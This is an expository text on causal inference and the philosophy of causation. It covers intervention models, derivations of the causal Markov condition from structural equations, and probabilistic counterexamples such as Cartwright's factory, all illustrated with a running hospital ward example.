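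An intervention can also give a variable new parents. Mascaro and Castelletti (2023), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions*, give the example of a city trying to improve its air quality. Banning cars from an area sets traffic to zero. Requiring particulate filters reduces traffic and changes how traffic affects air quality. Limiting the number of cars according to the initial air quality makes that initial quality a new cause of traffic. The truncated factorisation extends to all three policies, provided that the new graph has no cycle. The factorisation would not cover a rule that gave the ward's drug only to patients who had already recovered, unless the model distinguished recovery at different times.

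Dawid represents interventions within the graph by *regime nodes*. For treatment, this is a node F with a single arrow, F → T. F is 0 or 1 under the two hard interventions and "idle" when the doctors choose. The regime is not random, so it has no probability distribution, but Dawid and others have extended the rules of conditional independence to cover it. A variable is independent of F, given some others, if its distribution conditional on them is the same in every regime.

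We can then find out from the graph, by d-separation, which distributions must stay the same:

- Severity is independent of F, because the collider T blocks the path F → T ← S.
- Recovery is independent of F given S and T, so its table is the same in every regime.
- Recovery need not be independent of F given T alone, because conditioning on T opens the path F → T ← S → R.

The last point explains why the recovery rate with the drug is 0.58 when doctors choose and 0.70 when everyone gets it. If recovery were independent of F given T alone, the observed rate would apply directly to the intervention. Dawid calls this independence ignorability and thinks it is very rarely justified.

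Mascaro and Castelletti use similar nodes to state an *interventional Markov property* for a family of distributions, one for each experimental setting. Each distribution must satisfy the independences of the graph for its setting. A variable that is not a target in either of two settings must also have the same distribution given its parents in both. *Algebraic geometry of discrete interventional models* (2020) states that this invariance makes it possible to distinguish causal hypotheses by comparing observational and interventional data.

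In the ward, a randomised trial of the drug would single out the correct graph from the eight equivalent ones, which differ only in the direction of their arrows. Both arms of the trial have equally many severe cases, so treatment does not cause severity, and the arrow between them must be S → T. Recovery differs between the arms, so T → R, and S → R follows because the graph has no cycles. Discharge also differs, and treatment can affect it only through recovery, so R → D. Brouillard and colleagues show more generally that if the data include a separate intervention on each variable, only one graph remains. To recover that graph from the data, they need further assumptions, including an interventional form of faithfulness.

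### Dawid's case for separate causal assumptions

In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid argued for clearly separating formal causal language from intuitive causal assumptions. An ordinary directed acyclic graph looks the same whether it represents only independences or also the invariance of mechanisms under intervention, so readers can easily assume invariance without noticing. Regime nodes prevent this by making the claims of invariance explicit.

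Which variables have regime nodes determines which arrows have causal meaning. If we add a regime node for A to the three equivalent graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, we can distinguish the first from the other two, because A affects B and C only in the first. The other two remain equivalent, so the direction of the arrow between B and C still has no causal meaning. If every variable has its own regime node, reversing any arrow changes what the graph implies, so every arrow has causal meaning.

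Dawid warns against adding all these nodes routinely, because each one brings strong assumptions that need justification. To predict the effect of the drug, the hospital needs only the regime node for treatment. It has to assume that deciding to treat everyone would not change the share of severe cases or the tables for recovery and discharge. It does not have to consider what would happen if someone set a patient's severity directly, or whether that even makes sense.

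This criticism does not undermine the truncated factorisation, since Dawid's graphs with regime nodes yield the same formula. It does show that the formula's assumptions concern several regimes, so no analysis of a single distribution can establish them. But claims of invariance need evidence too. Outside a randomised trial, the hospital's main reason to believe that recovery is independent of F given S and T may be that severity seems to be the only factor relevant to recovery that doctors take into account. This is an informal judgement about common causes, the kind Dawid finds unclear. The hospital still has to make that judgement when it uses regime nodes, although they make it easier to see what the judgement has to support.

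### Defining the graph from interventions

A different approach starts with the results of interventions and derives the graph from them. Axioms for interventions differ in how much they assume. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023) has only two: intervening on no variables changes nothing, and intervened variables take the distribution that the intervention gives them. Neither implies modularity. At the other extreme, *Causality* (2018) derives the full truncated factorisation from axioms about a decision-maker's preferences.

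In *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions*, Sadeghi and Soo (2023) start with one joint distribution for each variable, which describes the whole system after a hard, randomised intervention on that variable. They do not assume a true causal graph or equations with error terms. They call one variable a *cause* of another if the two are dependent when someone intervenes on the first. In the simplest case, it is a *direct cause* if the two remain dependent given all the other causes of the second.

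These definitions let us reconstruct the ward's graph. In a trial that randomises treatment, recovery and discharge depend on treatment but severity does not, so treatment causes recovery and discharge. Treatment and discharge are independent given severity and recovery, so there is no arrow from treatment to discharge. Intervening on the other three variables gives the remaining arrows in the same way.

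Sadeghi and Soo's first axiom is that causation is transitive, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They give an example in which this fails. A affects how many coins someone tosses (always at least one), B is the full sequence of results, and C is the result of the first toss. A causes B and B causes C, but A does not cause C, because the number of tosses makes no difference to how the first coin lands.

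They prove from transitivity and two technical conditions on independence that the distribution after each intervention satisfies the Markov condition for the graph with the arrows into the target removed. To extend this result to the distribution without interventions, they add another axiom. Roughly, if two variables are independent given their causes after an intervention, they must also be independent given their causes when no one intervenes.

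One of the technical conditions, composition, excludes some simple mechanisms. It requires that a variable independent of each of two others is also independent of the two together. For example, suppose a stairwell lamp is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions, and the upper switch is up half the time, whatever the position of the lower one. The lower switch's position is then independent of whether the lamp is on, even under intervention, although flipping that switch always turns the lamp on or off. Composition fails here, and by Sadeghi and Soo's definition the lower switch is not a cause of the lamp's state.

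Their graphs can also contain double-headed arrows. The construction draws one between two variables with no ordinary arrow between them if they remain dependent given their causes, whichever other variable someone intervenes on. Sadeghi and Soo interpret this arrow as a sign of an unobserved common cause. It would join the two actors' illnesses if these were correlated even given the state of the food, whether the correlation came from a hidden cause or from chance mechanisms whose outcomes were not independent. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that the distribution is a product of one factor per variable given its parents. To get that factorisation, Sadeghi and Soo have to assume that there are no causal cycles and that variables which do not directly cause each other are independent given their causes.

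## Why deterministic mechanisms with independent errors satisfy the condition

The proof of the Markov condition for deterministic mechanisms assumes no conditional independences, only that the background factors are independent of one another.

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable,

Xi = fi(PA(Xi), Ui),

where the error term Ui stands for everything apart from the parents that helps to fix Xi. In the ward, the equation for discharge might distinguish three kinds of patient. One patient in ten leaves within the month whether or not they have recovered, one in ten stays in either case, and the other eight leave exactly if they have recovered. If UD is the patient's kind, R and UD together determine D with certainty. As long as the three kinds are equally common among patients who recover and patients who do not, someone who records only R and D will find the discharge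 rates in the ward's table, 0.9 and 0.1.

If the graph is acyclic and the error terms are jointly independent, the joint distribution of X1, …, Xn factorises along the graph. This theorem holds for functions of any form and for any distributions of the individual error terms. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls the theorem itself "The Causal Markov Condition". The theorem first appeared in Pearl and Verma's *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (1991), although Pearl considers it implicit in the 1984 paper by Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin.

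### The proof

We can number the variables so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. X1 has no parents, so it is a function of U1 alone. X2 is a function of U2 and perhaps X1, and therefore of U1 and U2. In the same way, X1, …, Xi−1 are all functions of U1, …, Ui−1. Since Ui is independent of these error terms taken together, it is also independent of X1, …, Xi−1 taken together.

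Now suppose that the earlier variables have the values x1, …, xi−1, and write pa for the values of Xi's parents among them. Then

P(Xi = x | x1, …, xi−1) = P(fi(pa, Ui) = x | x1, …, xi−1) = P(fi(pa, Ui) = x).

The first equality holds because the mechanism is deterministic, so once the parents have the values pa, Xi varies only with its own error term, Ui. The second holds because Ui is independent of the earlier variables. The result depends only on pa, so Xi is independent of the earlier variables given its parents. This is the ordered version of the Markov condition, which yields the product.

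The opening step also relies on determinism, because if X1 contained randomness beyond U1, Ui could be independent of U1 and still depend on X1.

In the ward, recovered patients go home, except those who always stay. The discharge error term determines who always stays, and it is independent of the three error terms that determine severity, treatment and recovery. Patients who always stay therefore make up a tenth of the recovered patients in every group, mild or severe, treated or untreated, so recovery screens off severity and treatment from discharge.

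*Is determinism more favorable than indeterminism for the causal Markov condition?* (Drouet 2008) sets out the proof for a system in which the parents alone determine each effect. Given its parents, each effect is constant and therefore independent of everything. A variable without parents is independent of its non-descendants because they are functions of other parentless variables. If the equations have error terms, we add these to the graph as parentless variables, and d-separation then gives the independences among the original variables.

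The error terms must be *jointly* independent. Suppose three variables, X1, X2 and X3, have no arrows between them and each equals its error term. U1 and U2 are fair coin tosses, and U3 records whether the two coins match. Any two of the error terms are independent, but X1 and X2 together fix X3, which violates the Markov condition. Each error term may combine several influences, and Drouet, following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, points out that the influences within one error term may depend on each other. Only the error terms themselves have to be jointly independent.

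### Feedback, shared causes and selection

If two variables affect each other, the variables cannot be numbered as the proof requires, and each of the two depends on the other's error term as well as its own. Forré and Mooij allow sufficiently weak feedback, but they need a stricter test than d-separation. In their test, conditioning on a non-collider blocks a path only if the path contains an arrow from that variable to one outside its own feedback loop.

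Dependent errors are a more common problem. Pearl illustrates them with a disease X and a symptom Y, both scaled to have variance 1:

X = UX,

Y = βX + UY.

The covariance of X and Y is β + Cov(UX, UY). If β is zero, the disease has no effect on the symptom and the graph has no arrow between them, but they still covary if their error terms do. Pearl attributes such a correlation to an unmeasured common cause. When the error terms covary, β is still the effect of the disease on the symptom, but it no longer equals the covariance of X and Y.

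The theorem's premises are sufficient for the factorisation but not necessary, since the Markov condition can hold even when the errors are dependent. In the ward example, the joint distribution still factorises if severity is left out, although severity is then part of the error terms for both treatment and recovery.

Pearl regards error terms as "part of physical reality", for example genes or social conditions, so whether they are independent is a question of fact. An analyst cannot make them independent by fitting a regression, which only ensures that the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictors. The usual reason for thinking the errors are independent is that the omitted causes of different variables have no common cause, an argument that applies Reichenbach's principle to the background factors. The theorem therefore derives the Markov condition for the modelled variables from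 determinism together with independence among the background factors.

Selection can make errors dependent even when they have no common cause, because choosing cases by a common effect amounts to conditioning on a collider. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives a medical example in which weight W and anxiety A are independent causes of hypertension H. With convenient units, the equations might be

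W = UW, A = UA, H = W + A + UH,

where the error terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Among people with the same level of hypertension, weight and anxiety then have a correlation of −0.5, because someone with low anxiety must owe their blood pressure to something else. The equations still hold for these people. But W and A are themselves error terms, so within this group the error terms are no longer independent.

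### Bread prices and sea levels

Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, argues that correlations can arise without any common cause or selection. British bread prices and the sea level in Venice have both risen steadily for centuries, so the sea level tends to be high in years when bread prices are high. Neither affects the other, and they need not have a common cause.

Suppose that the price of bread and the sea level each rise by one unit a year, plus or minus a small random amount, and that all these random amounts are independent. In a structural causal model with a separate variable for each year's price and each year's sea level, the graph consists of two unconnected chains, so the theorem implies that the price in 1900 is independent of the sea level in 1900. This independence holds across many possible histories, each with its own draw of the error terms. The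 sea in 1900 is no higher on average in the histories where bread is unusually expensive that year than in the rest. Sober's correlation is across the years of a single history. Those years are not independent draws from one distribution, because the expected values of both quantities rise over time. The yearly changes, however, are independent draws in this example, and the changes in price and sea level are uncorrelated.

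The example therefore does not refute the theorem, but it does count against inferring a causal connection from every correlation in data. Sober holds that attempts to defend the common cause principle against the example fail. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, distinguishes two kinds of defence, that the example does not conflict with the principle and that it does not matter in practice, and finds problems with both.

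### Papineau's theory of causation

Papineau quotes Pearl's remark that the possibility of causal inference is "a gift from the gods", and tries to explain it by proposing that the theorem's premises describe what causation is. On this account, X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a recursive system of deterministic laws with independent exogenous noise terms. A system is recursive if its laws can be ordered so that each quantity depends only on earlier ones and its own noise. Reichenbach's principle then follows from the theorem, because two quantities with no common ancestry in the laws depend on separate sets of noise terms and so are independent.

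Independence of the noise is meant to supply the direction of causation, which equations alone do not. We can rearrange the hypertension equations so that H comes first:

W = H − (UA + UH), A = H − (UW + UH).

The rearranged equations are as true as the originals, but each quantity now has a different noise term. The noise for H is UW + UA + UH, and the noise for W is −(UA + UH). Both contain UA and UH, and their correlation is −0.82. On Papineau's account, this correlation is why the rearranged equations do not make hypertension a cause of weight and anxiety.

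Papineau answers the apparent counterexamples by denying that systems of this type generate the correlations. Selecting people by their hypertension destroys the independence of the noise. The correlation between bread and water is between two features of the same year, whereas the laws connect each quantity with its own value in the year before. The drawback is that Reichenbach's principle then applies only to correlations between quantities that such a system governs. An investigator therefore has to judge what kind of process produced the data before drawing causal conclusions from it.

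Papineau thinks such systems are widespread because standard physical explanations of why heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones also combine deterministic equations with independent microscopic starting conditions. Causation would then be a macroscopic phenomenon that does not appear in a purely microscopic description.

### From probabilities back to functions

The converse of the theorem also holds. For every distribution that factorises along an acyclic graph, some deterministic model with the same graph and independent errors generates it. For recovery in the ward, let UR be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the patient recover if and only if UR is no greater than the table entry for their severity and treatment. A severe case then recovers with the drug if UR is at most 0.5, and without it if UR is at most 0.2. This deterministic equation reproduces the probabilities in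 the table.

Forré and Mooij prove the general version. For a variable X with parents Z, define

f(z, u) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x | Z = z) is at least u.

Then f(z, u) ≤ x exactly when u ≤ P(X ≤ x | Z = z). If U is uniform, this happens with probability P(X ≤ x | Z = z), so f(z, U) has the required distribution. The method extends to every standard Borel space, since we can code its elements as real numbers. Applying it to each variable, with an independent U for each, reproduces the whole product. As Dawid noted, the new model also agrees with the original mechanisms under every intervention.

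If the distribution does not factorise, we can still write each variable as a function of its parents and an error, but the errors will be dependent. For example, if the illnesses of Reichenbach's two actors were correlated even after the same meal, each illness could still be a function of the food and a uniform random number, but the two numbers would have to be correlated. A distribution thus factorises along a graph exactly when some deterministic model with that graph and independent errors generates it. To argue for the factorisation from independent errors, we need a reason other than the factorisation itself to believe that the errors are independent.

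The converse also makes trouble for Papineau, because the construction works for any ordering of the variables once the graph has enough arrows. Hypertension can come first after all:

H = N1, W = H/3 + N2, A = (H − W)/2 + N3.

If N1, N2 and N3 are independent and normal with variances 3, 2/3 and 1/2, these equations generate the same joint distribution as the originals. They are recursive and deterministic, and they make hypertension a cause of weight. Papineau accepts that one can contrive such systems but would exclude some because they are not genuinely lawlike, some because they cannot be embedded in larger systems of the same type, and some because they ignore the difference between macroscopic and microscopic quantities. The last objection seems to fit this case, since in terms of the original equations N3 is (A − UH)/2, which mixes a person's anxiety with microscopic noise. The embedding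 objection looks less promising, because the same construction lets us add further variables at the end of the reversed order. In any case, independent noise fixes the direction of causation only given a prior view about which quantities can count as noise.

### Why the functions are no evidence of hidden causes

The construction works for every probability table, including tables that describe irreducible chance, so its success cannot be evidence that some hidden factor always determines the outcome.

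A stronger result by Forré and Mooij provides an error term that reproduces the actual values of a variable, not merely their distribution. In the ward, we can wait until we know who has recovered and then give each patient a random number. A treated severe case who recovered gets a number between 0 and 0.5, and one who did not gets a number between 0.5 and 1. For untreated severe cases, the dividing line is 0.2, and we number the mild cases in the same way. The numbers are uniformly distributed within each group, so they are independent of severity and treatment. Together with severity and treatment, they determine every recovery. Yet nobody could have used them to predict a recovery, because we made them from the outcomes. By contrast, a laboratory could test for a resistant strain before treatment, and if the test predicted who recovered, that would be evidence of a hidden determining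 factor.

The functions are also far from unique. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example in which patients receive a dose T between 0 and 10, and their health Y is normally distributed around a mean m(T) with variance 1. The obvious equation is Y = m(T) + U, where U is a normal error with mean zero and variance 1. Because U is symmetric around zero, we could change its sign for all doses above 5 and get the same distribution of Y at every dose. In a third model, the error term is a random curve with one value for each possible dose, and the equation picks out the value at the dose received. No randomised trial could distinguish these models, although they disagree about how a particular patient would have fared on another dose. De Lara calls the choice between them arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

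A model of this form may not describe the world even if the world is deterministic, because determinism does not guarantee that suitable exogenous variables exist. Beckers points out that whatever determines a patient's recovery need not divide into variables that fix the outcome by a stable function.

Drouet cites Cartwright's list of what an error term contains: measurement errors, omitted factors, and any truly probabilistic element in how causes produce the effect. If UR includes the chance outcome, R is a function of S, T and UR even though nothing determined the recovery in advance. The proof of the theorem still works for such terms if they are independent, and the philosopher Daniel Steel uses them to extend the theorem to indeterministic systems. But the usual reason for expecting independence is that omitted causes of different variables have no common cause, which does not explain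 why the chance outcomes of two mechanisms with the same cause should be independent.

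## What probabilistic mechanisms require

If one cause acts on two effects through probabilistic mechanisms, each mechanism's table gives the probability of its own effect given the cause, but neither table gives the probability that both effects occur. The Markov factorisation calculates that probability by multiplying the two table entries. This is correct only if the chance outcomes of the two mechanisms are independent given the cause, which the tables don't guarantee.

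The tables do set limits. Let a and b be the probabilities of the two effects when the cause is present, and let q be the probability of both. One effect then occurs alone with probability a − q, the other occurs alone with probability b − q, and neither occurs with probability 1 − a − b + q. Since no probability can be negative,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(a, b).

When either mechanism is deterministic, a or b is 0 or 1, so the two limits coincide and the tables fix q. When both mechanisms are nearly deterministic, q can vary only slightly. For example, if both probabilities are 0.99, q lies between 0.98 and 0.99. The range is widest when both are 0.5, because the two effects might then always occur together or never occur together.

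A chain of causes leaves a similar gap, like the one between severity and discharge in the ward's tables. In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour (1999) mentions physical hysteresis, in which a system's earlier states affect its behaviour even given a description of its present state. Glymour thinks people ordinarily conclude in such cases that the description is incomplete.

If the variables are numbered so that causes come before their effects, the missing premise is that the outcome of each mechanism is independent of all lower-numbered variables, given the values of its parents. This premise is the ordered version of the Markov condition itself. For deterministic mechanisms, the condition follows from a separate assumption about the background factors. For probabilistic mechanisms, one can either assume the condition outright or describe chance in another way, so that the independence of chance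 becomes a separate premise.

### Cartwright's factory

*Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (Cartwright 1999) describes a case in which the premise is false. A city needs a chemical to treat its sewage and can buy it from either of two factories, Clean/Green and Cheap-but-Dirty. Cheap-but-Dirty uses a genuinely probabilistic process, which yields the chemical on 80 per cent of the days the factory runs. The process also yields a pollutant on exactly those days when it yields the chemical.

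Let A be 1 when Cheap-but-Dirty is running, C be 1 when it yields the chemical, and W be 1 when it yields the pollutant. The causal graph is C ← A → W. Given that the factory is running, the chemical and the pollutant each have probability 0.8, which leaves the four combinations open to different probabilities:

| Outcome when the factory runs | Markov factorisation | Cartwright's factory |
|---|---|---|
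| Chemical and pollutant | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Chemical only | 0.16 | 0 |
| Pollutant only | 0.16 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The separate probabilities of the chemical and the pollutant allow any joint probability from 0.6 to 0.8. In Cartwright's factory, it is 0.8. A city that relied on the factorisation would expect 16 pollution-free deliveries in every 100 days of operation and would get none.

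In Cartwright's story, the factory defends itself by arguing from the Markov condition that if it were a common cause of the chemical and the pollutant, the two would be independent given which factory the city had used. Since they are not, it concludes that the pollution must come from using the chemical at the sewage plant. Glymour objects that this defence is incoherent. If the plant's use of the chemical produced the pollution, the Markov condition would make pollution independent of which factory supplied the chemical, given that the chemical was present, and the story implies otherwise. This objection refutes the factory's defence but not Cartwright's example, because the true graph, in which the factory is a common cause, still violates the condition.

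### Chance as an extra variable

In 2005 Daniel Steel argued that the theorem for deterministic mechanisms extends to chancy ones. Steel's example, as Drouet presents it, is a "quantum car" that starts with an irreducible probability of 0.85 when someone turns the key. Let X1 be 1 if someone turns the key and X2 be 1 if the car starts. Then

X2 = U2 × X1,

where U2 is 1 with probability 0.85 and 0 otherwise. U2 does not stand for a hidden part of the ignition that settles whether the car will start. It represents the chance outcome itself. Since X1 and U2 together fix X2, the proof for deterministic mechanisms applies without change, provided that U2 is independent of U1, the variable that represents the reasons for turning the key.

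The independence of the chance variables matters when a single remote key operates two such cars. If each car has its own chance variable and the two are independent, both cars start with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. If one variable governs both cars, they both start with probability 0.85. Each car on its own behaves the same way in both cases. Independence seems the natural assumption for two cars parked apart, since each has its own ignition, whereas the factory has only one chemical process for both of its products.

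The theorem must therefore exclude a chance variable that enters two equations. Joint independence of the exogenous variables does not exclude it. For the factory, we can write

C = U × A, W = U × A,

where U is 1 with probability 0.8 and is independent of whatever decides whether the factory runs. The exogenous variables are jointly independent and the graph has no cycle, yet C and W always agree.

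Drouet's statement of Steel's theorem does not rule this out, and the sample model that accompanies it has one exogenous variable in two equations. The problem arises in the second half of the proof. The first half establishes the Markov condition for a larger graph that includes the chance variables, where C and W are independent given A and U. The second half removes any variable that is not a cause and uses d-separation to find the independences among the rest. But when we no longer condition on U, the path C ← U → W is open, so A alone does not d-separate C from W. The theorem covers the factory only if U counts as a common cause and stays in the graph. If U merely represents a chance outcome, the theorem needs a further clause that each such variable enters only one equation.

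Drouet accepts Steel's theorem and proof but raises the different objection that they do not make determinism unnecessary, because Steel's chance variables are not exogenous in the standard sense. Exogenous variables normally represent observable features of a system that have no causes in the model, such as whether lightning strikes in a model of forest fires. U1 in the car example fits this description, but U2 does not. In the factory, the only exogenous variable in the standard sense is A. The graph is acyclic and A, as a single variable, is trivially "jointly independent", but the Markov condition fails. Acyclicity and independent exogenous variables, in the standard sense, are therefore not enough to guarantee the condition.

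This is partly a dispute about terminology, and Drouet allows that Steel could define the term differently if the departure from normal usage were clear. But the choice of word matters, because someone told that the exogenous variables of a forest-fire model are independent will consider whether arsonists prefer stormy nights, but is unlikely to ask whether the chance outcomes of two mechanisms might be linked.

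Drouet's own proposal makes that question more obvious. It gives each variable separate error terms for omitted causes, for measurement errors and for the chancy action of each probabilistic cause. The Markov condition follows if the error terms of any two non-overlapping groups of variables are independent of each other. The factory's chancy action is now represented by one term for the chemical and another for the pollutant. These terms always have the same value, so the independence assumption is plainly false.

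Drouet identifies a limited sense in which determinism favours the Markov condition. Suppose a car starts whenever someone turns the key and there is petrol in the tank. The premise requires the omitted causes and measurement errors of different variables to be independent. If turning the key works only with probability 0.85, the premise also restricts the chance term this introduces. A chancy system that meets the premise would therefore still meet it if its mechanisms were made deterministic, but a deterministic system that meets it might not if its mechanisms were made chancy. Because the premise is sufficient but not necessary for the Markov condition, this comparison doesn't show how often chancy systems violate the condition.

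### Beckers's models

Beckers assumes the Markov condition instead of deriving it. Beckers defines a probabilistic nondeterministic model as having exogenous variables with a probability distribution, endogenous variables whose causes the model represents, and an acyclic graph. Each endogenous variable has a probability distribution for every setting of its parents, including exogenous ones. Endogenous variables can therefore still vary by chance when the values of all the exogenous variables are fixed.

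These ingredients do not yet determine a joint distribution. For models that meet a requirement called *Markovian*, Beckers assumes that it is the product

P(U, V) = [product of P(X | PA(X)) over the endogenous variables X] × [product of P(Ui) over the exogenous variables Ui],

where U and V stand for all the exogenous and all the endogenous variables. If every mechanism is deterministic, this follows from the independence of the exogenous variables. Otherwise it includes the additional assumption that the chance outcomes of different mechanisms are independent.

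Summing out the exogenous variables leaves a causal Bayesian network on the endogenous ones. The new table for X comes from averaging the old one over the exogenous parents of X:

P(X | endogenous parents) = the sum, over all settings u of the exogenous parents, of P(X | endogenous parents, u) × P(u).

For example, suppose half of the ward's patients carry a strain that responds well to the drug and half carry a resistant strain. Treated severe cases recover with probability 0.8 if they have the responsive strain and 0.2 if they have the resistant one. The averaged entry is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, as in the ward's table. The 0.5 reflects both the missing strain variable and chance that would remain if we knew the strain.

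The product of the averages is the correct joint distribution only if no exogenous variable has two children. In the introduction, Beckers includes this condition in the Markovian requirement by saying that no two endogenous variables may share an exogenous parent. The later definition instead requires that exogenous variables "do not share a child". Taken literally, this still allows one exogenous variable to act on two endogenous variables. It also rules out two exogenous variables acting on the same endogenous variable, which would be harmless because both would be summed out together.

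Suppose that, in the strain example, the strain also affects discharge, so that recovered patients leave within the month with probability 0.95 if they had the responsive strain and 0.85 if they had the resistant one. Suppose too that untreated severe cases recover with probability 0.2 whatever their strain. Among severe cases who recover, 80 per cent of the treated patients had the responsive strain, compared with 50 per cent of the untreated. Of these recovered patients, 93 per cent of the treated therefore leave within the month, compared with 90 per cent of the untreated, so recovery no longer screens off treatment from discharge.

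The factory fits no Markovian model of this kind with the graph C ← A → W. Without exogenous variables, Beckers's product gives a probability of 0.64 that the chemical and the pollutant are both produced. An exogenous variable that acted on both could raise this to the required 0.8, but the model would then not be Markovian.

### Laws without probabilities

Some indeterministic laws specify only which outcomes are possible. Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, gives the example of a law that a cannonball shot at a certain angle will land within a certain range. Barbero represents such laws as relations, which can link one setting of the causes to several values of the effect. Tomasz Wysocki has proposed similar models, and Beckers starts with a similar model before adding probabilities.

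Cartwright's factory is also a problem here. When it runs, one law allows the chemical to be present or absent, and another allows the same for the pollutant. In Beckers's version, every combination that satisfies each law separately is possible, so there should be four possible outcomes, but the factory has only two. However, a model without probabilities can detect only extreme violations of the Markov condition. If the chemical and the pollutant occurred together with probability 0.7, each alone with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.1, all four outcomes would be possible. The probabilities would still violate the condition, but the violation would not show up in the model.

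Barbero's models need not satisfy the Markov condition even in its non-probabilistic form, which Barbero describes as a key difference from Wysocki's models. The condition can fail because of the exogenous variables, not because the laws are chancy. Barbero describes a situation by a set of possible assignments of values to variables, and in such a set the values of exogenous variables can depend on each other even when the variables have no causal connection. For example, the set might include only assignments in which two switches are both up or both down.

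Parents are also harder to define without probabilities. According to Beckers, Wysocki counts X as a parent of Y only if a change in X can change which values of Y are possible. In the ward example, every table entry lies strictly between 0 and 1, so both values of every variable are always possible. By this definition, the drug would not be a parent of recovery, and the graph would have no arrows. Beckers rejects the definition because a cause can change the probabilities of an effect without making any value possible or impossible.

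### Is there always a finer variable?

A common defence of the Markov condition is that Cartwright's description of the factory leaves out a variable. *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward 1999) suggests that this variable is the firing of the chemical process. According to the summary in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (Gebharter and Retzlaff 2018), running the factory makes the process fire with probability 0.8, and the firing then determines both products. Given that the process has fired, the chemical, the pollutant and their joint occurrence all have probability 1; given that it has not, all three have probability 0. The firing therefore screens off the two products from each other.

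This is very plausible for a real factory. If a chemical always appears with a by-product, the obvious explanation is that a single reaction produces both. An engineer might detect the reaction from a rise in temperature before either product reached its tank.

Cartwright (2002) answered Hausman and Woodward in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*. According to Gebharter and Retzlaff, part of her answer was that the example never included such an intermediate event. They add that the firing might also act indeterministically. Suppose the process fires on 90 per cent of the days on which the factory runs, and each firing yields both products with probability 8/9 and neither with probability 1/9. Each product still has an overall probability of 0.8. But given a firing, the two occur together with probability 0.89, not the 0.79 that the factorisation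 gives. To restore screening off, we would need another variable between the firing and the products.

We can always define a variable that records, after the fact, whether both products appeared. This variable would screen them off from each other, but it would be no better evidence of an intermediate cause than random numbers made from the ward's recoveries are evidence of a hidden strain. Defenders of the Markov condition need an event that precedes the products and is not simply their appearance. Chemistry gives good reason to expect such an event in a real factory, but the probabilities alone cannot show that one must exist in every possible factory.

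Some defenders instead suggest that the chemical and the pollutant have a hidden common cause in addition to the factory. Gebharter and Retzlaff report an objection by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that a separate common cause should normally make the two products correlated even when the factory is idle, and they are not. But this objection does not apply to causes that work only when the factory is running. Suppose a catalyst is in good condition on 80 per cent of days, and the factory yields both products exactly when it runs with a good catalyst. Neither product appears on idle days, so they cannot be correlated on those days. Cartwright stipulates that there is no such catalyst, but someone investigating a real factory should look for one.

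The idea that one product causes the other is less promising. Gebharter and Retzlaff point out that putting the chemical into its storage tank by hand would not make the pollutant appear in the other tank.

### How much an imaginary factory proves

Glymour objects mainly that the factory does not exist. One could also "refute" special relativity by imagining a body with mass that accelerates past the speed of light. Glymour invites readers to use light bulbs and batteries, or household chemicals, to build a system without feedback that violates the Markov condition, and predicts that they will fail if they account for all the causes. Apparent violations are easy to produce by leaving out a common cause, grouping different values together, mixing systems with different probabilities or selecting cases by their effects. Glymour allows that genuine violations may exist, but considers it futile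 to rely on them.

Gebharter and Retzlaff reply that the factory illustrates a serious possibility, since no scientific evidence so far rules out large-scale common causes that fail to screen off their effects. The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Cartwright holds that the concept of probabilistic causality does not require screening off, and a coherent imaginary case is enough to support that claim, though not to show that the condition ever fails in practice. Glymour defends the condition as a generalisation supported by experience, and the independence of chance outcomes would have to be defended in the same way.

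Successful applications provide some support for the Markov condition, though it is often indirect. *Rabbit Hunting* describes a study of grass in the Cape Fear estuary, in which Glymour and colleagues analysed 14 variables from 45 observations using a method that assumed the condition. They concluded that only acidity directly influenced how much grass grew. The biologist who had collected the data had thought that salt mattered too, but a greenhouse experiment found that neither salt nor aeration had an effect when acidity was held constant. However, the study did not concern two products of a single chancy process, where a violation of the condition would be most likely.

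*Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* mentions a medical program that gave correct advice in 39 per cent of cases when it relied on logic alone. The figure rose to over 90 per cent with a Bayesian network, a model that satisfies the Markov condition by definition. Since the earlier program did not use probabilities, the improvement may have come more from adding them than from the particular independences built into the network.

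### Interactive forks

The idea that a common cause might leave its effects correlated is older than Cartwright's factory. The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of common cause. In a *conjunctive fork*, the effects are independent given the cause, as Reichenbach required. In an *interactive fork*, they remain correlated:

P(A and B | C) > P(A | C) × P(B | C).

Salmon thought that conservation laws could play a central role in interactive forks. Gebharter and Retzlaff describe a particle that may decay into two fragments, which fly off in opposite directions. Suppose the particle decays within an hour with probability 0.5 and, if it decays, each of two small regions on opposite sides of it receives a fragment with probability 0.1. The overall probability for each region is then 0.05. Because momentum is conserved, one region receives a fragment if and only if the other does,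 so the probability that both receive one is also 0.05, whereas the factorisation would give 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

Hausman and Woodward's remedy for the factory is not enough here. Suppose we add a variable for whether the particle has decayed. Given decay, the probability of a fragment in each region is 0.1, and the probability of fragments in both is also 0.1, but the factorisation gives 0.01 for both. We would also need a variable for the direction in which the particle breaks apart. If only the decay itself settles the direction, a critic can say that the variable is part of the outcome and not a cause of it. Schurz argues on theoretical grounds that decay involves no intermediate common cause.

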